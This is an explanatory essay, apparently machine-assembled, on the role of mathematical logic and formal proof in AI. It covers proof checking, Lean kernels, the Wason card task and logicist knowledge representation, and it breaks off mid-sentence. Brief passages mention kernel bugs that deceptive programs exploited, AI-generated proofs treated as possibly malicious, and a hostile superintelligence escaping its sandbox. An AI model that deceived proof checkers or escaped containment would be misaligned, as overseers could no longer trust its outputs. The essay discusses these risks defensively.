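# Will mathematical logic and proof play a large role in artificial intelligence?

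## What a formal proof is, and three jobs it could do in AI

Mathematical logic is the branch of mathematics that studies reasoning using exact languages and rules. Its central object is the formal proof, an argument spelled out so fully that a machine can check it. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how much artificial intelligence (AI) needs such proofs. Sceptics point out that people rarely reason this way, and neither do the AI systems that work best, so they expect logic to remain a specialist's tool. Others expect formal proof to become a main way to check AI systems' conclusions, or to build AI agents that have been proved in advance to behave well. The two camps often argue about different things, partly because logic could do several different jobs in AI and partly because they measure the size of its role differently.

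A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in a formal language, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier sentences in the list. A formal language is a set of symbols with a grammar exact enough that a program can check whether a given string is a sentence. Axioms are sentences the system accepts without proof. An inference rule allows a new sentence to be added once sentences of a certain form appear in the list.

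Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, illustrates the idea with a small theorem about whole numbers: if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. Two rules, called Chain and Step here, are enough to prove it. Chain lets us write x ≤ z from x ≤ y and y ≤ z, and Step lets us write x ≤ y + 1 from x ≤ y.

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ b | assumption |
| 2 | b ≤ c | assumption |
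| 3 | a ≤ c | Chain, from lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | a ≤ c + 1 | Step, from line 3 |

To check line 3, a program compares line 1 with the first part of Chain and records that x stands for a and y for b. It then compares line 2 with the second part, y ≤ z. Since y already stands for b, line 2 must begin with b. It does, so z stands for c. The rule now permits x ≤ z, that is, a ≤ c, which matches line 3 symbol for symbol. Line 4 passes in the same way. If the proof had cited line 2 before line 1, y would have stood for c, and the program would have rejected the step because line 1 doesn't begin with c. The check doesn't depend on a, b and c being numbers or on ≤ meaning "is at most", so it would run the same way if a meaningless symbol replaced ≤ throughout the rules and the proof.

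Such a check is only as reliable as the rules. An argument is valid if no situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, and a system of rules is sound if it yields only valid arguments. Chain and Step are sound for whole numbers. A rule that allowed cancelling any common factor would be unsound, because it would derive the false equation 5 = 9 from the true equation 5 × 0 = 9 × 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, the standard rules of logic also have the converse property, completeness, which means they supply a derivation for every valid argument.

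A valid proof can have false premises. If a is 7 and b and c are both 5, line 1 is false, and so is line 4, which becomes 7 ≤ 6. The proof is still correct, because it shows only that the conclusion holds if the assumptions do. That is usually enough in pure mathematics. But an AI system that reasons about patients or traffic gets many of its premises from observation, and no proof can establish that those are true.

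### Finding and checking

Checking the four lines took a handful of comparisons. Finding a proof can be much harder. A program could generate every string of symbols in order of length and run the checker on each, and it would eventually find a proof if one exists. But a language with 50 symbols has about 10^170 strings of length 100, and if no proof exists, the search never ends. Mathematicians and AI provers do better through skilled guessing, though it isn't guaranteed to find a proof.

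Formal proof is also limited in principle, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system with mechanically recognisable axioms, if it is rich enough for the arithmetic of whole numbers, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. This limits what can be proved but doesn't affect the checking of proofs. *Logic for Safety* (Omohundro, 2015) stresses that a computer can efficiently check any precise argument, whether from mathematics, engineering or economics, even though no mechanical procedure settles every statement.

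So nobody has to trust the person or program that found the proof. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) traces this pattern to LCF, a 1970s program in which an untrusted front end produced evidence and a small trusted checker validated it. In Amin's account, the evidence can come from a human, a language model or a search procedure.

Proof assistants apply this pattern. They are programs, such as Lean or Rocq, in which people or AI systems write definitions and proofs and which check them mechanically. In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organisation that develops Lean, distinguishes them from automated theorem provers, which would come up with the proofs themselves. For serious mathematics, Lean users write tactics, short commands that build the proof piece by piece, rather than typing out every elementary step. Two tactics suffice for Aryal's theorem.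 One obtains a ≤ c by transitivity and the other finishes the proof. Lean expands the tactics into a proof term, the full derivation, which has the form of a program. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. As Aryal notes, Lean sends the kernel only the proof term, not the tactics. The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks each step, and users do have to trust it.

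Designers keep kernels small so that people can inspect them. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code, which a person can check by hand, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. The proof itself may run to megabytes, but a doubter can also run it through a separate checker, a possibility Paulson (2022) discusses in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* under the name of the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. In *What is the kernel?*, ammkrn estimates that an amateur could write such a checker for Lean, though it would take more than an afternoon. Bugs in the rest of the proof assistant matter much less. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a paper on a verification project in Lean, explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

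Kernels have bugs too, and Lean's developers fixed two within a week in July 2026. Each had allowed a hostile program to trick the kernel into accepting a proof of False, Lean's standard contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it did not affect the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for suspicious proofs. Ramana Kumar found the other, which did get through that procedure. An independently written kernel called nanoda did not have Kumar's bug, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that Kumar showed one proof could exploit the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time.

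Both attacks required a program written to deceive, which an honest mathematician is unlikely to write by accident. The assumption of honesty is weaker for an AI system under pressure to produce proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. It recommends building them in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and then checking the result with several independent kernels.

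Even a perfect kernel can establish only that the formal statement has a proof. People still have to judge whether that statement matches what its author intended. If a file defines multiplication incorrectly, a correctly proved theorem about "multiplication" is about some other operation. The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what its readers think it means. It includes the kernel, the definitions, the statement and, if the proof concerns a machine or the physical world, the mathematical model of it.

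### Three jobs for logic

The sentence "logic will play a large role in AI" can make any of these claims:

- **Logic as medium.** Machines will think in logic: they will store what they know as formal sentences and reach decisions by inference.
- **Logic as theory.** Logic is the right theory for understanding reasoning, including a machine's reasoning about itself, whatever goes on inside the machine.
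- **Logic as check.** People will use logic to check what machines conclude, write or do.

Older surveys already separated some of these jobs. Robert C. Moore, in *The Role Of Logic In Artificial Intelligence*, listed three uses of logic: as an analytical tool, as a way to represent knowledge and reason with it, and as a programming language. The first is the theory job, and the other two both belong to the medium job. David Israel's *The Role(s) of Logic in Artificial Intelligence* names two roles, a source of languages for artificial reasoners and a source of analytical tools, and ranks the tools higher. Neither list has an obvious place for the job that has since drawn the most attention, checking the output of a machine that reasons in some quite different way.

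Any of the claims can be true while the others are false. For example, only the claim about the medium would be true of a diagnostic program that reasons entirely in logic, by applying several thousand if-then sentences about symptoms. The interesting question about the program, why it is right as often as it is, is statistical, because the answer depends on how well the sentences fit real patients. The hospital that uses it would judge it by comparing its diagnoses with what turned out to be wrong with people. A proof that a diagnosis follows from the program's sentences would not reassure anyone who doubted those sentences.

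Nate Soares held the theory claim but not the medium or check claims. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that used logic to study how advanced AI might reason. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had a dozen anonymous reviewers assess some of MIRI's papers. Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that practical advanced AI systems would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and he agreed with a reviewer that people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the systems they build. He still wanted logic because any capable reasoner has to cope with questions whose answers follow from information it already has but take too long to work out, such as what a long-running program will output. Logic was the main tool mathematics had for stating and manipulating claims of the form "this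 program outputs 7". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* makes the broader point that a logical theory can give insight into a reasoning problem without dictating how anyone builds the program.

Using proof only as a check is the easiest job to illustrate, because it has already happened. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and it had formulated its results fully in Lean, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported the next day. Even if the system behind the proof thinks by some statistical process that logic describes poorly, the kernel's acceptance of the proof would count just as much.

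Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a similar point in a 2013 discussion, which Open Philanthropy published as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He said that if part of a system works with proofs, we don't need to care what produces them, unless the producer is a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox. That exception is serious, and Lean's procedure for suspicious proofs also assumes that the sandbox holds.

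Separate claims can still support one another in practice. Soares denied that MIRI wanted to build AI systems out of theorem provers, but he hoped its theoretical work would push makers of verification software to develop tools that could handle self-modifying programs.

### What would count as a large role

The word "large" needs as much care as "logic". One measure is the share of all reasoning steps that are part of a formal proof. Another is the share of important decisions that rest on a proof. One can also ask whether a system's safety case would fail without the proof. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

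The answers can differ sharply within a single system. Amin built an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that lets a running program change the rule for applying functions. Each change must come with a Lean proof that whatever worked before still gives the same result. One accepted change lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4), formerly meaningless, evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) is still 3. The kernel rejects a change that would double every numeric result. Ordinary computation in this system involves no proofs, so logic has almost no role if we count steps, but it governs every important decision if those are the changes to the rule. The safety case also depends on the proofs, because tests could cover only some of the infinitely many programs that a change might break.

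A decision can rest on a proof without needing one, though. For example, a bank might decide to use a routine because it has been formally verified, even though ordinary testing would have shown it to be reliable enough.

Sceptics tend to judge the role of proof by how many of an AI's reasoning steps would use it. One of the reviewers whom Soares answered expected future agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it is useful but do not fundamentally reason by proving theorems. Someone could agree with this reviewer and still think proof is indispensable at a few points.

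The 2013 conversation went much the same way. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, suspected that MIRI wanted a theorem prover where statistical testing would be enough, and argued against relying entirely on formal proof. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, replied that nobody does so even for a robot bound for Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware. The two sides roughly agreed on how much of the work proof would do, but disagreed about how far testing could be trusted for the rest. Yudkowsky trusted a thousand independent trials to predict the next trial of the same kind, but doubted that they would predict how a superintelligent system would behave in circumstances its testers had been unable to produce. Steinhardt thought that a system that broke down so easily outside its tests would probably not have worked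 well in the first place. How much a safety case needs proof depends largely on which of them is right.

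## The argument that everyday reasoning contains little proof

Sceptics about the role of proof in AI usually begin with how people reason. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most conclusions that people reach in daily life do not follow deductively, that is, by a valid argument, from what they know.
2. People do poorly on abstract tests of deduction, yet they manage daily life well.
3. Even mathematicians seldom write formal proofs.
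4. A useful AI will mostly have to do the kind of reasoning that people do in daily life.

The sceptics conclude that proof will be a small part of AI. Evidence supports each of their claims about people, though they sometimes infer too much from it. The weakest step in the argument is applying these claims to machines.

### What follows and what to believe

A woman hears a key in the front door at six o'clock and concludes that her husband is home. The sound doesn't prove this, because a neighbour with a spare key could have made the same sound. Her reasoning is defeasible, which means that it is reasonable now but she may have to withdraw the conclusion when she learns more. A doctor's diagnosis is usually defeasible too, and so is a guess about why a friend hasn't called.

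The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that even when a conclusion does follow from its premises, logic does less to settle what a person should believe than it seems to. He made the case in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) and developed it in *Change in View* (1986, reprinted in part in 2008). Logical implication is a relation between statements that holds whether or not anyone believes them. Harman uses "reasoning" to mean the process by which a person revises her beliefs, dropping some and adding others.

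Modus ponens is the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Suppose a man believes that a restaurant's website lists Monday hours, and that if it does, the restaurant is open on Mondays. It follows that the restaurant is open on Mondays. He goes there on a Monday and finds it shut for good. Modus ponens still holds, but he shouldn't believe its conclusion. He should give up one of his two earlier beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which.

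Harman's other main point is that drawing every consequence of a belief would clutter the mind, because each belief has infinitely many consequences and nearly all are useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the example of someone who believes she is wearing blue socks and could therefore deduce that either she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly. A person who drew every such conclusion would have no time or memory left for anything else. The AI researcher Jon Doyle used a similar point against colleagues who took most reasoning to be deduction. He observed in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987) that choosing which consequences to draw requires expectations about their usefulness, and that these expectations depend on the reasoner's aims. Two agents with identical beliefs might be "competent or comatose", depending on their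 motivations.

Logic may still constrain what people should believe. Philosophers have looked for "bridge principles" that connect facts about what follows from what with norms for belief. The crudest one requires people to believe everything their beliefs imply. It fails because it would clutter their minds with trivial beliefs, and because the shortest proof of some consequence might have more steps than the visible universe has protons. A more modest principle is that people have reason not to disbelieve a conclusion while believing premises that imply it. The man outside the restaurant can satisfy this principle by giving up either belief. The woman in blue socks satisfies it without thinking about pigs, since she can't disbelieve a statement she has never considered.

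On this view, logic rules out certain combinations of beliefs but doesn't determine what people should think next. Harman was open to a similar view. He suspected that logic had some special connection with reasoning and tried to find it in the way people seek explanations, but he called his attempt a failure. He also thought people should sometimes tolerate a contradiction if they can keep it isolated and have no time to work out which belief to drop.

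### How uncertainty adds up

A defender of deduction could reply that the woman at home left out a premise. If we add "only my husband ever comes in at six", her conclusion follows. Adding a premise can turn any inference into a deduction, but the added premise is usually uncertain, which makes the conclusion uncertain too.

The logician Ernest Adams worked out how much it can inherit. Call the probability that a statement is false its improbability. In a valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of the premises:

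U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + … + U(premise n)

If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the probability that some premise is false, which is at most the sum of each premise's probability of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with first proving this result, in 1966.

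If a deductive argument has three premises, each with a probability of 0.95, their improbabilities add up to 0.15, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.85. With twenty such premises, the improbabilities add up to 1, and the conclusion is no longer guaranteed any probability above zero. Adams and Levine pointed out the general rule in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. If each premise has improbability ε and the argument needs all of them, the guarantee is gone once there are 1/ε premises.

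A lottery shows that the worst case can occur. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win. For each ticket, the statement that it will lose has a probability of 0.999. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. In *Change in View*, Harman found it wrong to say that a buyer knows her ticket will lose, even though her losing may be more probable than much of what she learns from newspapers.

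The worst case occurs only if the errors never coincide. If the twenty premises are independent and each have a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.36, which is still too low to rely on.

People can do better when their evidence is redundant. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people call themselves Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 of them are Democrats depends on all 1,000 answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the improbabilities add up to 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. But the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats fails only if at least 30 of the 629 are not Democrats. The expected number of errors among the 629 is 6.29, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21, even if the errors are not independent. The weaker conclusion is therefore at least 79%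 probable.

Adams and Levine thought that real reasoning from many uncertain premises typically has some redundancy of this kind, which supports the sceptics. A person who judges from many overlapping clues that a colleague is unhappy can be right even if several of the clues mislead, while a long deduction fails if a single necessary step does. But the bound also shows that long deductions are safe when their premises are nearly certain. Twenty premises with a probability of 0.999 each guarantee a conclusion with a probability of at least 0.98. How far deduction can go outside mathematics depends on how reliable the premises are, which varies greatly between a payroll database and a camera image of a busy street, for example.

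### The four-card test

The best-known evidence that people are bad at deduction comes from a test that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. The experimenter lays out four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and explains that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must say which cards to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

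The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule allows even numbers behind consonants. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students chose A and 7. Another 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone.

Wason's task became one of the most studied in the psychology of reasoning. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and sorted them by kind of rule. Abstract rules concern letters and numbers. Everyday rules concern familiar matters, such as which transport someone takes to which town. Deontic rules govern what people may or must do, and participants look for possible rule-breakers. The table gives the four selections that most studies report, labelled with Wason's cards.

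| Kind of rule | Experiments | A only | A and 4 | A, 4 and 7 | A and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Deontic | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

These percentages leave out everyone who made some other selection, so they overstate the success rate. In one experiment, 20 of 351 participants chose the correct pair. That is 6% of all participants, but 9% of those who made one of the four listed selections.

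In the standard deontic example, from 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers in a bar, enforcing a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stood for drinkers. About three quarters of the participants correctly checked the beer drinker and the underage person, Nautilus reports. If people solved these problems by applying a formal rule for "if", they should do equally well whether the sentence is about vowels or beer.

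One explanation, the "memory cueing hypothesis" described by Valiña and Martín, is that a familiar setting helps because people can recall relevant experience. A rule about postage on letters helped mainly those who already knew such a rule, but Ragni and colleagues note that some rules about what people may or must do help even when they are unfamiliar. The bar problem is also a different task, because the police officer takes the drinking age for granted and looks for people breaking it, whereas Wason's participants had to find out whether the rule itself was true.

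### Were the participants wrong?

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the usual choice of cards is sensible. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994) compares the task to testing whether eating tripe makes people sick. An investigator can question a tripe eater, a tripe avoider, a sick person or a well person. In their model, she compares two hypotheses, that everyone who eats tripe gets sick and that tripe has nothing to do with sickness. She questions the person whose answer she expects to reduce her uncertainty most.

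Suppose she starts by thinking the hypotheses equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. One person in ten eats tripe, and one in ten of those who avoid it feels sick anyway. If tripe always causes sickness, 53% of sick people have eaten it, but if it has no effect, only 10% have. Asking a sick person about tripe is therefore quite informative. But a well person will probably say he hasn't eaten tripe whichever hypothesis is true. He could refute the tripe hypothesis by saying he has, but the chance of that is only 5%.

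Oaksford and Chater's formula gives these expected reductions in uncertainty:

| Person questioned | Equivalent card | If tripe eating and sickness are rare | If half of people eat tripe and half of the rest are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripe eater | A | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Sick person | 4 | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Well person | 7 | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Tripe avoider | K | 0 bits | 0 bits |

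The order matches the order in which people tend to choose the cards when both properties are rare, but the 7 becomes far more informative than the 4 when they are common, so the explanation depends on people assuming that the properties in a rule are rare. McKenzie and Mikkelsen found in 2000 that people do tend to assume this when they hear a statement of the form "if p then q".

Jonathan Evans and David Over objected to both the model's standard of rationality and its fit to the data, while Donald Laming argued that a correct probabilistic analysis agrees with logic. *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater's reply, summarises these objections and answers with a modified model. Ragni and colleagues later set Oaksford and Chater's theory aside because it predicted only which cards people tend to choose together, not how often they make each selection. They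 found that an older theory, which holds that people differ in how fully they recognise the importance of cards that could falsify the rule, fitted the data better.

Wason's wording is also a problem for the model. His rule was about four cards on a table, and among those cards the 7 can break the rule and the 4 cannot, however rare vowels are. *From is to ought, and back* explains that Oaksford and Chater read "if vowel, then even number" as a statement about a conditional probability. Participants may well have understood it that way, and if so they gave a reasonable answer to a different question. That would explain how people can fail the test and still learn efficiently from experience, as the sceptics' argument requires.

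Other psychologists denied that the results count against logic. Lance Rips, in *The Psychology of Proof* (1994), and Martin Braine and David O'Brien, in *Mental Logic* (1998), held that people have a small stock of inference rules that they apply quickly and reliably. One is modus ponens, and another leads from "p or q" and "not p" to "q". We use the second without noticing. If Ann is at the museum or the concert, and she isn't at the museum, we look for her at the concert. But the stock does not include modus tollens, which leads from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". To reach that conclusion, people have to suppose p, derive q and notice that this contradicts "not q". This would explain why nearly everyone sees that the A matters and few think of the 7. The theory has more trouble explaining why people choose the 4, which they would do if they took the rule to work in both directions,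 and why a rule's subject matter has such a large effect.

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen, in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008), argued that participants do use logic, but a different one. Participants have to decide what the rule means before they can reason about it, and the instructions leave much of that open. When Stenning and van Lambalgen talked participants through the task, some thought that a rule could have exceptions, so a single odd card would not refute it. Others wanted to see the back of the first card before deciding on the next. The drinking rule avoids these difficulties because each drinker either complies or doesn't. Some of the interpretations people adopt require a nonmonotonic logic, a formal system for defeasible reasoning. Fiedler and Elqayam, in *Pragmatics*, likewise treat the card task as one of a class of problems whose correct solution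 depends on how people interpret them.

These replies show that people often use deduction in daily life, as when someone deduces that they should look for Ann at the concert. But even according to the mental-logic theories, these deductions are only a few steps long, and people neither write them down nor check them. The replies therefore don't refute the sceptics' claim that people get by without formal proof.

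### What mathematicians write

Even mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols and leave out steps that their readers can supply. People disagree about whether such a proof gets its value from a formal proof that someone could write.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, use the name "Standard View" for the position that an informal proof is evidence that a formal one exists. Jeremy Avigad, who defends it, holds that anyone willing to do enough work can turn a correct informal proof into a formal one. On this view, mathematicians who judge a proof correct are in effect judging that the formal version exists, whether or not they think of it that way. Jody Azzouni argues that this explains why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct.

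Weatherall and Wolfson argue that being formalizable is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable, meaning useful for what mathematicians are trying to do. It isn't sufficient because a formally correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, or may be impossible for a human to understand. They cite the mathematician William Thurston on the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a massive computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over the proof reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

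They give several arguments that formalizability isn't necessary. No single formal system can be the test, because Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent used methods that go beyond arithmetic, and logicians still value it. Mathematicians also almost never settle a dispute over a new proof by formalizing it. And some failed proofs have been very productive. Henri Poincaré's papers founding algebraic topology, written from the 1890s on, were full of errors. One error, a false claim about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere, led him to a counterexample and to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied topologists for a century.

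But Weatherall and Wolfson don't give an example of an accepted, error-free proof that no formal system could capture, and they doubt that anyone could give one. They expect that if mathematicians accepted a proof that fitted no known system, logicians would build a new system for it. They compare logic to an engineer's model of the strains in a bridge, which can show where the design may be flawed even though it doesn't hold the bridge up.

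This concession matters more for AI than the rest of their argument. They ask what makes a proof a contribution to mathematics, while someone checking an AI system's work often only needs to know whether a statement is true. An engineer who wants to know whether a control program can ever divide by zero doesn't need an illuminating proof. Poincaré's mistake inspired good mathematics, but nobody should have relied on the false claim in the meantime.

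Formal proofs are rare in mathematics partly because they take a lot of work to write, so their rarity is also weak evidence of how useful they would be. A mathematician who writes out every step spends a great deal of time on details that colleagues would have accepted anyway. That is a good reason for her not to do it, but a much weaker one if a machine can easily write the details. Someone would still have to choose among the different ways of formalizing an informal argument.

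### From people to machines

Even if people rarely use proof, machines need not reason as people do, and some of the human limits behind the argument apply to machines only weakly. Harman's warning about clutter is partly about a person's limited memory and time, but a computer can derive a million consequences in search of one useful fact and discard the rest. A short program can easily solve Wason's card problem by checking every possible hidden side. People are also bad at long multiplication, yet arithmetic is central to computing, so human weakness at a task can be a reason to give it to a machine.

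Machines that learn from human writing may share some human weaknesses in reasoning. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reported in 2024 that the subject matter of a problem affected the models' reasoning much as it affects people's. But a language model can pass a deduction to a separate program whose answer does not depend on the subject matter.

Other limits apply to machines as much as to people. Adams's bound still restricts them, because a faster processor doesn't make a camera image or a patient's account of his symptoms any more certain. When a machine finds that its beliefs lead to a false conclusion, it too must decide which of them to give up. An AI system that works in a kitchen or a clinic will therefore spend most of its effort on perception, estimates and guesses that it may have to revise. The sceptics are probably right that few of its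 reasoning steps will belong to proofs.

Even if everyday reasoning contains little proof, proof could still matter, because much can depend on a few steps, as it does in Amin's interpreter. *The Role(s) of Logic in Artificial Intelligence* assumes that the intelligent behaviour AI researchers aim for requires valid reasoning. Doyle thought that deduction played only a small role in reasoning, but he still wanted researchers to specify formally what an agent believes, prefers and plans before they build it.

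A hospital system that proposes a drug dose might use an enormous number of statistical calculations to read the notes, guess the diagnosis and choose the drug. It could then prove in a few lines, from the patient's recorded weight and a table of limits, that the dose is below the maximum. This proof would be a tiny part of its work, but it could prevent a fatal overdose however badly the earlier calculations had gone. If the recorded weight has a 1% chance of being wrong and the limit in the table a 0.1% chance, the dose is still below the true maximum with a probability of at least 0.989, by Adams's bound. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the recorded weight, so weighing the patient again could reduce it most.

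## Logic as the language in which a machine thinks

The hospital system that proves a dose safe would use logic only for its last step. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted a machine to use logic for the whole process. In 1958 he proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language and decide what to do by deduction. AI researchers call McCarthy and his followers logicists. They have tried harder than anyone else to make machines think in logic, and their difficulties are one reason many AI researchers still expect little from it.

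### Knowledge as sentences

McCarthy liked sentences because one sentence can serve many purposes. The sentence "rowing boats need oars" could help one program plan a river crossing and another estimate a boat's value, and whoever supplies it doesn't need to know how either program works. If the same knowledge is written into the first program's code, the second can't use it. In *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy described the usual ways of teaching programs as "education by brain surgery". The advice taker was supposed to improve when people simply told it things.

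Deduction can produce actions as well as beliefs. Suppose a robot stores this axiom about safes, in which s stands for a situation, meaning the state of the world at a moment:

has(p, k, s) and fits(k, b) and at(p, b, s) → open(b, result(p, unlock(b, k), s))

In words, if person p has key k, k fits safe b, and p is at b, then b is open in the situation that results when p unlocks b with k. The robot is also given the facts that it has key K1, that K1 fits the safe, and that it is at the safe in the present situation, S0. We then ask it to prove that the safe is open in some situation. The axiom supplies one, result(Robot, unlock(Safe, K1), S0), whose name contains the plan to unlock the safe with K1. A program that proves theorems can therefore also solve practical problems.

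Patrick Hayes proposed to do this on a large scale. His 1978 "Naive Physics Manifesto" called for a formal theory of everything ordinary people know about the physical world, organised in clusters of closely linked concepts. Researchers could work out what people know about liquids, for instance, before deciding how a program would use that knowledge.

McCarthy shared the aim but thought Hayes had built on the wrong concepts. His *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) explain why everyday physics is hard to formalize. People reason about physical events without exact measurements, a precise theory or a clear boundary between the event and the rest of the world. For example, someone with a watch can measure a building's height by dropping a barometer from the roof. If the barometer falls for three seconds, the formula s = ½gt² gives a height of about 44 metres. The person needs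 common sense to decide what to time and which formula to use before doing the arithmetic.

### The block of unknown colour

Many AI researchers preferred simpler ways of storing knowledge. Allen Newell, another of the field's founders, argued in 1980 that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge, and that intelligent agents shouldn't use it for reasoning. Moore replied with a puzzle in *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (1982). Three blocks, A, B and C, stand in a row in that order. A is green, C is blue, and we don't know the colour of B. Is there a green block next to a block that isn't green?

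There is a green block next to one that isn't green. If B is green, it is next to C, which isn't. If B isn't green, it is next to A, which is. We can be certain of the answer without knowing which pair of blocks makes it true.

A table with one colour for each block can't express what we know about B. To solve the puzzle, a program has to recognise that B is either green or not green, consider each case, and conclude that some pair fits the description, without identifying the pair. Moore thought any subject could require such reasoning. A doctor who can't decide between two diagnoses may not need to if both call for the same treatment. The medical programs of the time managed this only where their designers had foreseen the case and written a special rule for it.

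Moore's answer to anyone who proposed to handle the puzzle without logic was that if a system can represent "one or the other" and reason by cases, then to that extent it is a logic and reasons deductively. This makes his conclusion hard to dispute, but also weaker than it looks. He showed that an intelligent machine must be able to do certain things that logic describes, but not that it must do them by applying rules to stored formulas.

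Moore also had to explain why programs that worked this way had performed badly. In the late 1960s, researchers had described problems in logic and given them to general theorem provers, but the number of possible inferences grew so fast that even moderately complex problems took too long. Moore blamed poor control over the order of inference. For example, one rule might state that a person is Jewish if their mother is. A program that applies this rule backwards to determine whether David is Jewish must check his mother, then her mother, and so on without end. If it applies the rule forwards from a known fact about David's grandmother, it reaches David in two steps. Other rules work better backwards, so the program needs guidance on how to use each one. Logic programming languages such as Prolog avoid much of the trouble by restricting what programmers can express, so that they can anticipate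 the course of the deduction.

### What an action leaves unchanged

Even with perfect control, a program can deduce only what its axioms imply, and axioms about everyday life imply much less than the people who write them expect. Suppose a program plans to telephone Ann by looking up her number and then dialling it. Its axioms imply that dialling will reach her if she is at home and the program has a telephone. Both conditions hold in situation S0. But the program will dial in S1, after looking up the number, and no axiom implies that either condition will still hold then. To complete the proof, somebody must add an axiom that looking up a number doesn't change whether people are at home or whether the program has a telephone.

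McCarthy and Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. A program that represents 100 actions and 1,000 changeable facts may need up to 100,000 statements that a particular action does not change a particular fact.

Engineers soon found a way round the problem. In STRIPS, a planning system by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, each action came with a list of facts to add to the database and a list of facts to delete, and the program left everything else as it was. But this procedure updates a database rather than making an inference in logic. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to keep the description similarly short within ordinary logic, by writing for each fact one axiom that lists every action that can change it. That reduces the 100,000 statements to about 1,000, if the lists are complete.

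Listing every exception to a rule is hard. Nilsson's draft *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1987) repeats McCarthy's example of the rule that a car will start if the fuel tank isn't empty and the driver turns the key. The rule fails if the carburettor is broken, the tank is full of water, or someone has pushed a potato into the exhaust pipe. The qualification problem is that however many exceptions we add, someone can think of another. Even a complete list would be little use, because the program would have to prove that there was no potato in the exhaust pipe before it could conclude that the car would start.

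### Birds that fly

People deal with exceptions by assuming that things are normal until they learn otherwise. Ordinary logic can't do this because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion, since the original proof still works. In the late 1970s logicists began to build nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can remove an earlier conclusion.

The standard example concerns a bird called Tweety. McCarthy's version of nonmonotonic logic, circumscription, starts from a hedged rule:

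bird(x) and not abnormal(x) → flies(x)

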